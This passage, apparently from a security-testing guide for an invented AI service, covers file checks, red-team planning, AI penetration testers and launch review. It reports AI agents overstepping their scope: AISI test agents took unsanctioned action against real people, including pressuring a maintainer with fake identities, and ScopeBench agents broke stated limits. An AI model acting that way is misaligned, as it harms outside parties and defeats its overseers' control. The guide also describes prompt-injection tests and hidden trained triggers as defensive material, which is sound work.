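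### Checks on imported models and datasets

The same problem affects files. The invented company receives new releases of its licensed model, and its engineers download other models and datasets for experiments. Loading one of these files can run code if the format allows it, so each file should pass several checks before anyone loads it on a live worker.

The first check is the publisher's signature, which must cover the whole package because checking only the weights would miss malicious content elsewhere in it. Many models come with a chat template, a short text pattern that arranges a conversation in the format the model needs. CERT/CC (2026) described a flaw in SGLang that let a malicious template run code when the server used the model to rank search results.

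The company should also accept only formats that cannot carry code. trackr.live's blog post *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume* recommends safetensors for weights and Parquet for datasets, instead of pickle files and loading scripts. This protects the company only if the loading software enforces it. In late July 2026, CERT/CC reported six more SGLang flaws. One was that, when loading weights from a Hugging Face repository, SGLang could fall back to a less strict method that accepted pickle files. A company with a written safetensors-only policy could therefore still run a pickle file, so the coverage table includes a test that submits a banned file.

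Scanning helps find known malicious files, but a scanner that looks for a list of dangerous commands will miss any command that is not on it. SGLang had such a filter, and another of the July flaws was a way around its incomplete list. An allowlist of the few harmless things a file may contain is safer. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists other ways to escape a scanner that reads text, including compressed archives, compiled code and very large files. The company should reject files that its scanner cannot open or read in full, because many tools skip them.

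A file scanner also cannot detect hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model. The company can test the model's answers, but it is unlikely to guess the phrase that triggers the behaviour.

The last check is to load the file on an isolated, temporary machine with no internet connection and no real credentials. The machine records every program that starts, every file that opens and every attempted connection. Fake credentials left on it can reveal whether anything searches for secrets. Testers should use every function that the live service will use, because a malicious template runs only when something uses it. Afterwards, they delete the machine and keep its records.

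A file that does nothing suspicious during inspection may still be unsafe, because malicious code might wait for a certain date or for signs that it has reached a real service. So the limits on live workers matter even for files that pass every check.

### Testing document workers as hard as the public API

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began with a dataset that ran code on a processing worker through both a loader that could fetch and run code from elsewhere and a template in the dataset's configuration. Chizhik (2026), in *Hugging Face Hacked*, points out that both were convenience features. He argues that anyone who processes outside data is in effect running other people's code, and needs the controls used on a machine that builds software.

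According to techscoop's *Hugging Face AI-Agent Breach*, Hugging Face's own dataset library has required users to give explicit permission before it runs a loading script. Details of the vulnerable production code are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether that safeguard was missing, switched off or bypassed. Even when a library has a safeguard, programs that use the library may not apply it.

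The invented service has no dataset loaders, but its document workers do a similar job. If each of the 200 customers uploads 50 files a day, the workers open 10,000 files from outside the company daily. Many come from people who are not customers, such as landlords and suppliers.

Testers should start as a customer and upload unusual files of every type the service accepts, including damaged files, archives that expand to an enormous size, and files whose names could place them in another folder. One of the SGLang flaws from May was a failure to check file names for this. The files should also contain links, because a document worker that automatically loads the images in a file could contact the metadata service. One of SGLang's July flaws similarly made the server fetch whatever address a user gave for an image, including internal addresses.

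These tests should send files directly to the queue, because the upload page may reject file types that the queue would accept. The system passes if a bad file ends only its own job, the worker makes no outside connection, and the next customer's job starts on a clean worker. The team also needs to see the failure in its logs, because a worker that restarts 500 times in a night may be under attack.

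Testers then take control of one document worker while it processes a test customer's file. They try to open other customers' files, search the retrieval database, obtain a broader credential and connect to an inference worker. The company should give this work as much time as the public API, because the document workers are more exposed to hostile material, even though the API is more visible. If it has 20 days of testing to divide between the two, each should get 10.

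### AI-Infra-Guard: one framework for four layers

Some of this testing can be automated. In June 2026, Yang and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Tencent, described AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source framework that tests AI agents and the systems around them. They mainly argue that different flaws need different kinds of evidence. Testers can tell from a version number that a server is out of date, but they have to converse with an agent to find out whether it will reveal a password. Yang and colleagues recommend the method that uses the fewest resources while still producing the necessary evidence.

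| Layer | What the framework looks for | Method | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Exposed or outdated AI software | 1,443 vulnerability rules for 75 products | None |
| Tools | Flaws in MCP servers and in skills, packages that add abilities to an agent | A language model reads the code or calls the tools | Skills only |
| Agent behaviour | Leaked secrets, misused tools, obedience to hidden instructions, access to other users' data | A language model converses with the agent | None |
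| Model | Answers the model should refuse to give | More than 26 attack methods and about 7,250 prompts | None |

The invented company could copy how the framework confirms some findings. To test whether an agent can be tricked into fetching an outside page, the framework puts a secret word on a page it controls and reports a flaw only if the word appears in the agent's reply. It also bases its verdict on a tool's response, because a malicious request isn't evidence of a flaw if the tool refuses it. Instructions hidden in the code could trick the model that reads it, so the framework treats everything the model reads as untrusted and prevents the model from opening files outside the project.

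Yang and colleagues measured accuracy only for the skill scanner. They tested it on SkillTrustBench, their own benchmark of 5,520 cases drawn from 62,652 skills in online marketplaces. Across nine language models, the scanner caught 94.9% to 99.7% of the harmful skills and wrongly flagged 1.2% to 18.7% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score, catching 99.7% and wrongly flagging 6.6%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 96.4% and wrongly flagged 1.2%.

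These are good results, but the published rates imply that about 70% of the skills in the test set were harmful, which is unusual. If a company scanned 1,000 skills and only 20 were harmful, the scanner with Opus 4.6 would catch all 20 but also flag about 65 harmless ones, so more than three-quarters of its warnings would be false. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it would catch about 19 and wrongly flag about 12. The rates also fit a test of only 390 harmful and 166 harmless skills, about a tenth of the benchmark. If that is right, Gemini's 1.2% false-positive rate comes from two mistakes, and another sample could easily give a different figure.

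For the infrastructure layer, Yang and colleagues say their rule counts describe scope, not effectiveness. Some of the scanner's design choices could make it miss flaws. AI products often have irregular version names, so the scanner converts them into numbers it can compare. It treats "latest" as higher than any real version, so a server that reports its version as "latest" would look fully patched even if nobody had updated it for a year. It also treats a preview release such as 1.0.0rc1 as the final 1.0.0, which would hide a flaw that the final release fixed. When the scanner cannot find a version, it reports every known flaw in that product, which is safer but produces more false alarms.

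The other modules leave gaps too. The module that audits MCP servers focuses on flaws that an attacker can trigger over a network, so the company needs a separate test for an intruder who already controls the machine. The module that converses with agents stops testing for a type of flaw once it has confirmed one example. This saves money, but the company has to run the module again after each fix because other flaws of the same type may remain.

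AI-Infra-Guard would still be useful to the invented company as a quick first check. It would not replace most of the coverage table, because it cannot determine which of the 200 customers a document belongs to or how long a backup should be kept.

### Looking for gaps with NIST's draft taxonomy

A company that writes its own list of tests will tend to include only the attacks it has already thought of, and an outside list can help fill the gaps. On 9 November 2026, NIST published a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), which classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agents, which now have their own index. It follows the 2025 edition (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025).

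The draft's keywords include four kinds of attack. Comparing them with the coverage table turns up several omissions.

| Kind of attack | Example in the invented service | Test to add |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning, or corrupting what a system learns from or looks up | A supplier's letter gives a false lease date, and the model repeats it | Upload two documents that disagree and check that the answer names its source |
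| Evasion, or altering input so that a model misjudges it | A user changes a few words so that a filter no longer recognises a harmful request | Reword requests that the filter blocks and check the service's other safeguards |
| Privacy breach | A customer detects another's prompt from a fast reply | Compare response times between two test customers |
| Abuse | A customer uses the service to write thousands of phishing emails | Send unrelated requests in bulk and see whether anyone notices |

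Omitting the response-time test is embarrassing, because the company gave each customer a separate cache specifically to avoid leaking information through response times. The test is easy to miss because it involves both the inference server and the accelerator, and each one's team may assume the other is running it.

How much the testers know also matters. A test by someone who has never seen the service shows what a stranger could find in the time available, but a former contractor would already know the names of internal programs and where settings files are usually kept. Giving testers that information makes the test harder to pass and saves them from spending their first week finding it out.

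NIST is accepting comments on the draft until 18 December, so the categories may change. The company should record which edition it used and repeat the comparison when the final version appears. Because the draft classifies attacks on machine learning, the comparison might not reveal a missing test of backups or employee laptops.

### What a clean jailbreak test leaves out

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a request it should refuse. Companies often test for jailbreaks before launch because the tools are easy to run and produce a single number. Suppose the invented company sends its model all of AI-Infra-Guard's roughly 7,250 prompts and none succeeds. If those prompts were a random sample of what users might send, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 2,400 user prompts would succeed. Attackers don't choose their prompts at random, so that figure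 is optimistic.

The result is almost no evidence of whether the servers are secure. In one of the SGLang flaws from July, an outsider could make a server with no API keys send out all of its model's weights. In another, a server with only an administrator key would reveal API keys to anyone who requested its settings. Neither flaw involves prompting the model, so a model that refused every harmful prompt would be just as easy to steal.

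A jailbreak test also misses a credential with too much access. If a document worker can read all 200 customers' files, an intruder on that worker can copy them without sending the model a prompt. The test runs from an ordinary customer's account and doesn't use the worker's credential, so it would give the same result whether that credential opened one customer's files or all of them.

According to Yang and colleagues' comparison of security tools, four popular frameworks for testing models and agents (garak, PyRIT, promptfoo and DeepTeam) do not examine infrastructure. The comparison favours their own product, the only one with a tick in every column, but these four leave out infrastructure because they work by sending text to a model or agent and evaluating the response.

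Jailbreak tests matter more for infrastructure when a model can take actions. In the planned reminder feature, a model that follows an instruction hidden in a lease might try to search other documents or create a reminder the user did not want. The tool's permissions should prevent this, but they may go untested if the model ignores the hidden instructions. The team can repeat the test with the model replaced by a simple program that follows every hidden instruction. If that program can create a reminder without the user's approval, the permission check is broken, and the company should fix it even if the real model has refused every time.

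## Planning and running the red-team exercise

A control can pass its own test and still fail when an intruder reaches it by an unexpected route. In *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, Grzelak, Olive and Pande describe how Google checks its AI systems and warn that testing components separately does not guarantee the security of the whole. The invented company has tested each layer of its service, so its red team can now attack all the layers together. The exercise also shows whether staff notice an intruder and how quickly they can stop one.

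### Objectives, scope and permission

The team takes three objectives from the threat model, covering its two highest-ranked assets and the model weights:

- read a document that belongs to another customer;
- copy a decoy weights file out of the service;
- alter a model release so that an inference worker loads it.

The red team's targets are all harmless. One is a document that belongs to a fictitious customer and contains a made-up phrase, which the team can quote to prove that it read the text. Another is a decoy file that holds 50 gigabytes of random numbers and has the same permissions and alerts as the real model weights beside it. The team also tries to alter a release, changing only one harmless setting from the approved version. This covers the threat of stolen credentials, since an outsider who signed in as the build pipeline could also alter a release.

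The scope is the list of systems the team may attack. Companies often want to leave out systems that are old, fragile or due for replacement, but these would be attractive starting points for an intruder. A scope limited to the model would have excluded the exposed address in the banking chatbot test that Daniels and Muneer describe. Grzelak and colleagues point to tools that companies build in-house to prepare training data. These often lack strong security, so red teams need permission to attack them. The invented company's equivalent is the script engineers use to export test questions. If the company has to exclude a system, the final report should list the exclusion and who decided on it.

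The team also needs rules of conduct. *ATOBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI penetration testers, includes rules that would suit human testers too. They prohibit destructive actions, attempts to overload a service and bulk copying of data. They require testers to treat everything the target displays as untrusted, and to support each finding with the request they sent and the response they received. The invented company would have to make an exception to allow bulk copying of the decoy weights only.

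The company can authorise attacks only on what it controls. The cloud provider owns the machines, the model's developer owns the weights, and other companies may run the sign-in service and the code repository. Each has to agree in writing or have published rules that allow the test. A request for permission should list the systems, the dates, the IP addresses the team will use and a phone number that someone answers at night. If the sign-in provider refuses, the team doesn't attack that provider's systems, and the company supplies a signed-in account so the exercise can continue.

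### Starting outside or inside

A red team that starts outside the service has what a stranger could get, such as a public web address and perhaps an ordinary customer account. It may find forgotten machines, weak sign-in pages and staff who open malicious attachments. An assumed breach test, which starts inside the service, is more likely to find excessive permissions, unchecked connections and alerts that reach no one.

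A red team that starts from outside may never get past the gateway. Suppose four testers cost $5,200 a day between them, or $52,000 for a ten-day exercise, and have a one in four chance of getting in. On average, the company would pay for four exercises, or $208,000, to get one that tested anything inside. An assumed breach test of the same length costs $52,000 and starts testing inside on the first morning.

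An assumed breach test starts with the red team already inside, so it can't show how likely a break-in is, and engineers may dismiss its findings because they think nobody could get that far. The Hugging Face breach, which spread from a single dataset worker, is a good counterexample. The invented company can spend two days testing from outside and six on assumed breach, starting from positions an intruder could plausibly reach.

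### Internal and external testers

Employees cost less than external testers, already know the service and can repeat a test next month. They also share many of the designers' assumptions and may not want to embarrass a colleague. External testers have seen how other companies' systems fail, and customers are more likely to believe their report, but they need time to learn how the service works. The $5,200 above is based on two external testers at $2,000 a day each and two employees at $600 a day each.

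A mixed team also searches more widely. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked ten professionals to attack a university network of about 8,000 machines for up to ten hours each. Between them they found 49 different flaws, but most of those flaws were each found by only one or two testers. If each tester has a 15% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one of four testers working separately finds it is only 48%. The invented service is much smaller than a university network, so its team should do better, but it will probably still miss something.

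Employees should not test systems they built. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets binding standards for financial firms that use their own testers. *EU Delegated Regulation on threat-led penetration testing published in OJ* (2025), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, says the standards ensure independence and competence. The invented company isn't subject to these standards, but its internal testers can report to the chief executive instead of the head of the team they are testing.

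### Who knows about the exercise, and who can stop it

The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out how to run red-team tests on the live systems of financial firms. Under the framework, only a small control team inside the firm knows about the test and manages it. If the defenders knew, they would be watching for the attack, and their detection time would be a poor measure of how quickly they would detect a real one. Lin and colleagues' study has this weakness because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked.

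The invented company's control team could be the head of security, the lawyer and one senior platform engineer. The testers keep a timestamped log of everything they do and share it with the control team. When an on-call engineer reports something strange, the control team can check within minutes whether the testers caused it. If they didn't, the exercise stops, because there may be a real intruder.

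The exercise should also stop if the team finds real personal data, reaches a system outside the scope or makes the service fail. Under ECB (2025) guidance, the control team's leader can suspend a test that risks damaging data or disrupting important services. If the test cannot continue any other way, the attackers and defenders may then continue it together, with approval from the authority's test manager.

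A stop procedure has to work even when a tester's computer does not respond. Lin and colleagues could stop an AI agent in three independent ways: by killing its process, shutting down its machine or cutting the machine's network connection. The invented company should test each of its own stop methods on the first morning.

The defenders also need a plan. Saul (2026), who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends deciding in advance what staff can isolate without breaking production, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) also recommends naming the people who may take containment actions, and approving and testing those actions beforehand. At the invented company, the on-call engineer could shut down any one inference worker without asking, because the other seven would keep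 running. Shutting down the retrieval database would stop the whole service, so the head of platform, or a deputy at night, could make that decision.

### A two-week plan

Because the service has not opened, the human testers can attack the real production system while it contains only made-up customers. The company should also generate realistic traffic, because a few hundred test requests would be far easier to notice on an otherwise silent system than among 100,000 genuine questions a day.

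| Working days | Starting position | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Rehearse the stop procedure and check the decoys and logs |
| 2–3 | A stranger, then a customer with a valid account | Any of the three |
| 4–5 | Control of one document worker | Read another customer's document |
| 6–7 | Control of one inference worker | Copy the decoy weights |
| 8–9 | A build engineer's laptop | Alter a model release |
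| 10 | None | Replay the attacks with the defenders |

If a control holds for half a day, the control team records that and gives the testers the access they were trying to get. This lets the testers move on to the next control instead of spending both days on one.

On the last day, the testers repeat each step while the defenders look for traces of it in their logs. This is called purple teaming because it combines the attackers' red team with the defenders' blue team. The ECB requires a similar session within ten weeks of the attack phase, but people remember more if it is held the next day.

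Two weeks is short for a red-team exercise. The ECB's guidance requires at least 12 weeks of active testing. A team with two days per objective can't imitate an intruder who waits a month between steps, so the company will learn little about how well it can detect slow attacks.

### Measuring detection and containment

For each objective, the control team records how far the testers got, which control stopped them, and how long detection and containment took. Detection time runs from the first action that left a trace until a person recognises it as a possible attack, so an unread alert doesn't count as detection. Containment time runs from detection until the testers have lost their access, which they confirm by trying to use it again.

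Here is a set of invented results:

| Objective | How far the testers got | What stopped them | Detection | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read another customer's document | Sent searches from the document worker | The database, which lets document workers write but not search | 12 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Copy the decoy weights | Sent out 1.8 of 50 gigabytes in replies to a test account | The on-call engineer, who shut down the worker | 3 hours | 1 hour |
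| Alter a model release | Put an altered file among the approved releases | The workers' signature check | Never | None |

The altered release revealed a serious problem, even though the testers did not fully achieve any of their objectives. The signature check was the only control that worked. Nobody noticed the testers in the build pipeline, and a real intruder could have stayed there for months looking for the signing key.

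If outgoing data is limited to 1 megabit a second, a thief can take 1.8 gigabytes of the weights in the four hours between the start of the copying and containment, which is less than 4% of the file. But a thief who had first compressed the weights to a sixteenth of their size could take about 58% of them, so the company should try to shorten the three hours that passed before anyone noticed.

Documents take only seconds to copy, so fast detection and containment can only limit how many of them the intruder reads.

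Recording detection time and containment time separately shows which of them needs work. In July 2026, AI agents that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the activity began on 25 July, an alert came on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. Halving the containment time would have saved at most half an hour out of about three days. AISI's general security monitoring had caught unusual data transfers, but AISI had no live monitoring of the agents' test. It is now adding monitoring that can flag or block such actions immediately.

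### What 30 detected intrusions prove

Three objectives are too few to estimate how often the defenders miss an attack. Suppose the company also stages 30 short intrusions over several months and the defenders detect them all. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of detecting all 30 is (1 − p)³⁰. The highest miss rate that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes the chance equal to 5%:

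p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

If the defenders detect all 30 staged intrusions, they could still be missing up to about 9.5% of intrusions, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 staged intrusions without a miss, and lowering it to 1% would take 299. If the defenders missed one of the 30, the limit would rise to about 15%.

The calculation assumes that the intrusions are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the others. If the testers used three methods ten times each, and the defenders always detect or always miss a given method, the company has in effect run only three trials, and the limit is 63%. Defenders also become more alert after they catch the first intruder, so they detect later ones more easily. Attackers learn from earlier attempts too. During the AISI incident, one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and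 used.

The staged intrusions also have to be representative of real ones, and they probably won't be, because attackers look for routes that defenders miss. Suppose there are 20 ways into the service, and the defenders always detect 19 of them and never detect the last. If the testers choose a way in at random each time, there is a 21% chance that none of the 30 intrusions uses the undetected route. An attacker who discovers that route will use it every time, and the defenders will miss every attack. Attackers can look for such routes by practising against copies of common security products, as the laboratory in GAO's report did.

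The company should therefore treat 9.5% as the limit only for the kinds of intrusion it staged. It would learn more from ten different methods used three times each than from one method used 30 times, even though the formula gives the same limit for both.

### What AI testers add

AI agents can try more routes into a system than a small human team. CISA reported in November 2026 that it had responded to numerous US incidents in which attackers used software with AI agents to automate stages of an attack. The techniques and the exploited flaws were not new, but the attackers could target more organisations and try more paths into each one. An exercise with only human testers may therefore be slower and narrower than the attacks the service will face.

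Lin and colleagues compared their ten professionals with several AI systems, including two versions of their own system, ARTEMIS. The better version came second, ahead of nine of the professionals. Nine of its 11 findings were valid. ARTEMIS ran up to eight agents at once, so it could investigate several leads immediately. By contrast, one of the professionals noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

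ARTEMIS and the professionals also made different mistakes. ARTEMIS reported successful sign-ins when the server had only redirected it to the login page. It also missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found, because exploiting it required a graphical interface. But both versions of ARTEMIS got into an old server that the professionals gave up on when their browsers wouldn't load its page. The study used models from 2025, and current ones are much more capable, so some of ARTEMIS's weaknesses have probably shrunk.

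The savings are smaller than they first appear. Lin and colleagues compare $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional, but the $18 version finished behind five of the professionals, and only 55% of its findings were valid. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. The $18 and $59 rates cover the use of the models and exclude the researcher who watched the agents throughout and the staff who checked their findings.

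### Why AI testers need hard limits

An AI tester may attack targets it has no permission to test. AISI gave agents a security challenge and internet access to download tools, and in 10 of 122 runs they acted outside the test's scope. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid such actions, and some had received faulty instructions that made the challenge seem impossible to solve within its scope.

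Clear instructions reduce a model's out-of-scope attacks but don't reliably prevent them. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested a model with its cyber safeguards turned off in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. They found that an explicit statement of scope reduced out-of-scope attacks from 26 of 50 simulated runs to 4 of 49.

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 30 tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a stated limit. Depending on the model, agents broke the limit in 13% to 66% of runs. Real tasks usually have a permitted solution, so these rates are probably higher than a company would see. On average, stating the limit in a formal list of rules worked no better than stating it in a casual message. In 331 of the 558 runs with a violation, the agent did not submit the answer it was looking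 for, so reading only the final results would have missed most violations.

Caldwell and colleagues found those 331 by having another AI model read the record of every action. An expert then checked 50 runs this judge had flagged and 50 it hadn't, and found 36 violations, all in the flagged runs. The judge could still be missing up to about 18% of violations, because finding none in 50 unflagged runs allows for about 51 among all 882, compared with roughly 238 real violations among the flagged runs. The formula for the staged intrusions would put the miss rate at no more than 8%, but it doesn't account for flagged runs making up half of the expert's sample and only 27% of all the runs the judge reviewed. The judge would be useful for monitoring an AI tester, but the company also needs limits that don't depend on a model's judgement.

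In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published key practices for securing AI test environments, which CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) describes as the federal government's most detailed guidance on the subject. The agencies tell organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. They recommend disposable machines, a strict list of permitted network connections and a way to stop an agent quickly. They also advise having both people and AI systems test the safeguards on agents before organisations rely on them, but using AI testers only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. They leave how to test critical systems with AI to future work.

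The invented company can follow this advice by running its AI testing agents in an isolated copy of the service. The copy has no internet connection, no real credentials and no route to the production system or the company's email. As *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026) recommends, a separate program checks each action before an agent can carry it out. Before the exercise starts, a person and then an AI agent try to reach a decoy server just outside the copy, and the company fixes any gap that lets them through.

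A copy of the production system is safer to attack, but it may differ from production. The AI testers will miss real flaws if the copy's network rules are stricter, and will report flaws that production doesn't have if the copy's accounts have broader access. The company should build the copy and production from the same configuration files and compare their permissions, network rules and software versions on the day the exercise starts. Human testers should then try to reproduce the AI testers' findings on production and spend extra time on anything the copy lacks, such as the real sign-in service.

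### From a finding to a fix

If the testers find a leftover maintenance account whose password is in a file on every worker, deleting the account would remove that flaw. At Google, according to Grzelak and colleagues, a red-team finding also goes to the people who scan for known flaws, the people who detect attacks and the people who design future products.

The invented company can do the same:

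1. The platform team deletes the account and checks the logs for earlier use of it.
2. The security team searches every machine for similar accounts and stored passwords, and adds that search to its nightly scan.
3. The security team creates an alert for any attempt to use the deleted account.
4. The AI engineers change the way they build workers so that a release containing a stored password fails.

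The nightly scan also saves time in later exercises. Grzelak and colleagues say that automating the search for common flaws lets Google's red teams concentrate on new kinds of attack. They don't say how long Google takes to fix what its red teams find, so their account is more useful as a process to copy than as a guide to how quickly flaws should be fixed.

Findings often stay open because nobody owns them, for example when the report assigns one to "engineering". Each finding needs a named owner, a deadline and, if the fix will take more than a few days, a temporary safeguard. The owner is usually the person responsible for the safeguard that failed. When a finding involves several teams, the control team should choose one owner before the exercise ends, while everyone is still available.

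The tester who found the flaw should also test the fix, because the engineer who wrote the fix will tend to check only what they changed. The tester first repeats the original attack, then tries a variation. For example, if the engineers removed the password from the file, the tester checks whether an intruder on the worker could still read it in the program's startup settings. The retest should also confirm that the new alert reaches the on-call engineer. The company can then turn the attack into an automatic test and run it on every release, since a later change could bring the old account back.

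## Deciding whether to launch and when to test again

After the tests and the red-team exercise, the invented company has a list of findings, some of them unresolved. It holds a launch review to decide whether to release the service anyway. The review ends when one person signs a written record.

### The launch review

For each harmful outcome near the top of the threat model, reviewers need to see which test was designed to cause it, what happened, which software versions the testers used and who retested any fix. They also need a list of the systems the red team could not attack. They should treat an untested control as a failed one, or teams will have a reason to skip the tests they expect to fail.

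A finding blocks the launch if an intruder could use it, alone or with other open findings, to reach customers' documents, the model weights or the control plane. It also blocks the launch if it could lead to harm that nobody would notice. The company may accept other findings for a limited time if a named person accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards. Each acceptance needs an owner, a temporary safeguard and an expiry date. If the flaw is still there on that date, the company turns off the affected feature or the person who accepted the risk has to sign again.

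In their 2024 guidance, NSA and its partners advise organisations to document threats, potential impacts and risk acceptance, but they don't say which findings should stop a launch. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers who sign it to record why they consider a model's risks acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The invented company can do the same. For example, if it accepts a flaw because a feature is off, turning the feature on immediately cancels the acceptance.

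The chief executive signs the launch decision after the head of security gives a written recommendation. The head of security can't sign it, because the company's responsibility table bars people from approving exceptions to safeguards they answer for. The head of product is also a poor choice, because a delay would count against them. If the chief executive overrules the head of security, the record should include the objection.

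### Four findings from the invented service

| Finding | Severity by itself | Where it could lead | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inference server has a published flaw in an optional feature that is off | Critical | Nowhere while the feature stays off | Accept for 30 days |
| The retrieval database has a maintenance address that answers searches without the gateway's signed note | Medium | Every customer's documents | Block |
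| Nobody noticed an altered release among the approved ones | High | Altered software on every worker, if the intruder also gets the signing key | Block until an alert works |
| Staff took four hours to detect and stop the copying of the decoy weights | Medium | The licensed model | Accept for 30 days with a lower limit on outgoing data |

The AI testers found the maintenance address in the isolated copy of the service, and a human tester confirmed it on production. The finding is rated medium because nobody can reach the address from the internet, so an attacker would first have to control a machine inside the cluster. But the document workers run inside the cluster, open 10,000 files from outside the company each day, and need a database connection for their normal work. A malicious upload that took over one of them could use the maintenance address to read any customer's passages. During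 the exercise, the database refused the red team's searches from a document worker, but the maintenance address bypasses the program that refused them.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone takes over a document worker in the first year. If the address is open, the chance of losing customers' documents this way is also about 10%. Closing it would force the intruder to find another flaw, and if the chance of finding one is 1 in 20, the risk falls to 0.5%. An engineer can close the address in half a day, so the company should delay the launch to do it.

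Researchers also often examine flaws one at a time. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 120 studies of the security of AI model services and found that only seven covered more than one layer of a service.

Leaving the critical flaw unpatched is safer for now, because upgrading the inference server the day before launch would put an untested version into production. The company will wait for the first scheduled update. Until then, a nightly scan checks that the affected feature is off and its port is closed.

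The slow response to the copying is acceptable only with a temporary safeguard. At the current limit of 1 megabit a second, a thief who had compressed the 50-gigabyte model to a sixteenth of its size would need about 6.9 hours to copy it, less than three hours longer than the staff took to respond. Halving the limit would increase that to 13.9 hours and still leave room for peak traffic of about 0.4 megabits a second. The company can use the 30 days to build an automatic cut-off.

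### Rehearsing revocation, rollback and disconnection

The company should rehearse three emergency measures before launch and set a time limit for each. If any measure takes longer than its limit, the launch does not go ahead, because the company is relying on these measures to contain the risks it has accepted.

To rehearse credential revocation, the control team tells the on-call engineer that someone has stolen the key the gateway uses to sign its notes. The engineer replaces the key while a tester with a copy of the old one keeps trying to use it. The rehearsal ends when every service refuses the tester's notes and the made-up customers can get answers again. The tester should also keep a database connection open throughout, because revoking a credential does not always close connections already opened with it.

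The team then practises replacing every credential at once, as Hugging Face had to after its breach. If the service has 60 credentials and each takes ten minutes to replace by hand, the job takes ten hours, so the company needs a script to replace them.

NSA and its partners recommend being able to return quickly to the last known good state if an update causes problems or an attacker compromises the system. It can be hard to tell which state was good. If a company publishes a release every week and an intruder has been altering them for three weeks, the last three are suspect. The company therefore needs to keep several older releases, with their hashes, where nobody can change them.

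Rollback can also conflict with other safeguards. An older release may include an inference server that the company withdrew because of a flaw, and the policy service will rightly block that release. If the company packages the model separately from the server software, it can return to an older model while keeping the patched server. Before the first launch there is no earlier release in production, so the team can practise rollback with two versions of the model from its developer.

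NSA and its partners recommend having a way to disconnect all inbound connections in a major incident. The invented company should also close outbound connections, because an intruder's program may already be sending data out. The log store has to keep working, and engineers should isolate suspect workers instead of deleting them, since their memory may contain evidence. The person authorised to disconnect the service should practise doing it from home at night. The team should also rehearse reconnecting, because thousands of users retrying at once could overload eight workers.

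### A staged release

The company could open the service to five customers for two weeks, then 40 for another two weeks, and then all 200. The EU's Code of Practice gives the same idea as an example of a safety measure, with access limited to vetted users at first and widened as monitoring results come in.

With 500 questions a day from each customer, the first stage would produce 35,000 questions. A fault that affected one question in 10,000 would have about a 97% chance of appearing at least once. A small group is much less likely to reveal leaks between particular customers, because five customers form only ten pairs, while 40 form 780 and 200 form 19,900. A first stage with no leaks is therefore weak evidence that the service will keep 200 customers' data apart.

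The company should decide in advance which signals will halt the release, since a team that has just launched will be tempted to explain them away.

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| An answer to one customer contains the made-up phrase from another's documents | Disconnect the service |
| A database search has no matching question at the gateway | Replace the gateway's signing key and disconnect the service if the searches continue |
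| A worker is running software that nobody approved | Isolate the worker and add no customers |
| A worker reaches its limit on outgoing data | Cut off its traffic and add no customers |
| A serious alert goes unread for 30 minutes | Add no customers until someone is reliably on call |

If each of these signals has a 1% chance of a false alarm each day, there is about a 75% chance of at least one false alarm in the first four weeks. Most responses should therefore cause little disruption, such as a pause in adding customers. Disconnecting the service stops everyone's work, so the company should reserve that for strong evidence of a leak.

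### Does testing before launch go out of date too quickly?

Security test results can soon go out of date because attackers find new techniques, researchers publish new flaws in serving software, and the company keeps changing its own code.

The objection also has a theoretical version. In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev. It said the proof implied that no set of guardrails can stop every prompt designed to get around it. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, builds on the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true statement. The proof uses a later version of that result, by Gregory Chaitin, and goes roughly like this:

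1. A policy forbids certain prompts. If prompts can be any length, there are infinitely many forbidden ones, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text.
2. A checker is a fixed program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify.
3. Choose a large number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
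4. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of that statement for some forbidden prompt. Someone could then write a program that tries every forbidden prompt and every possible proof, in order of length, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
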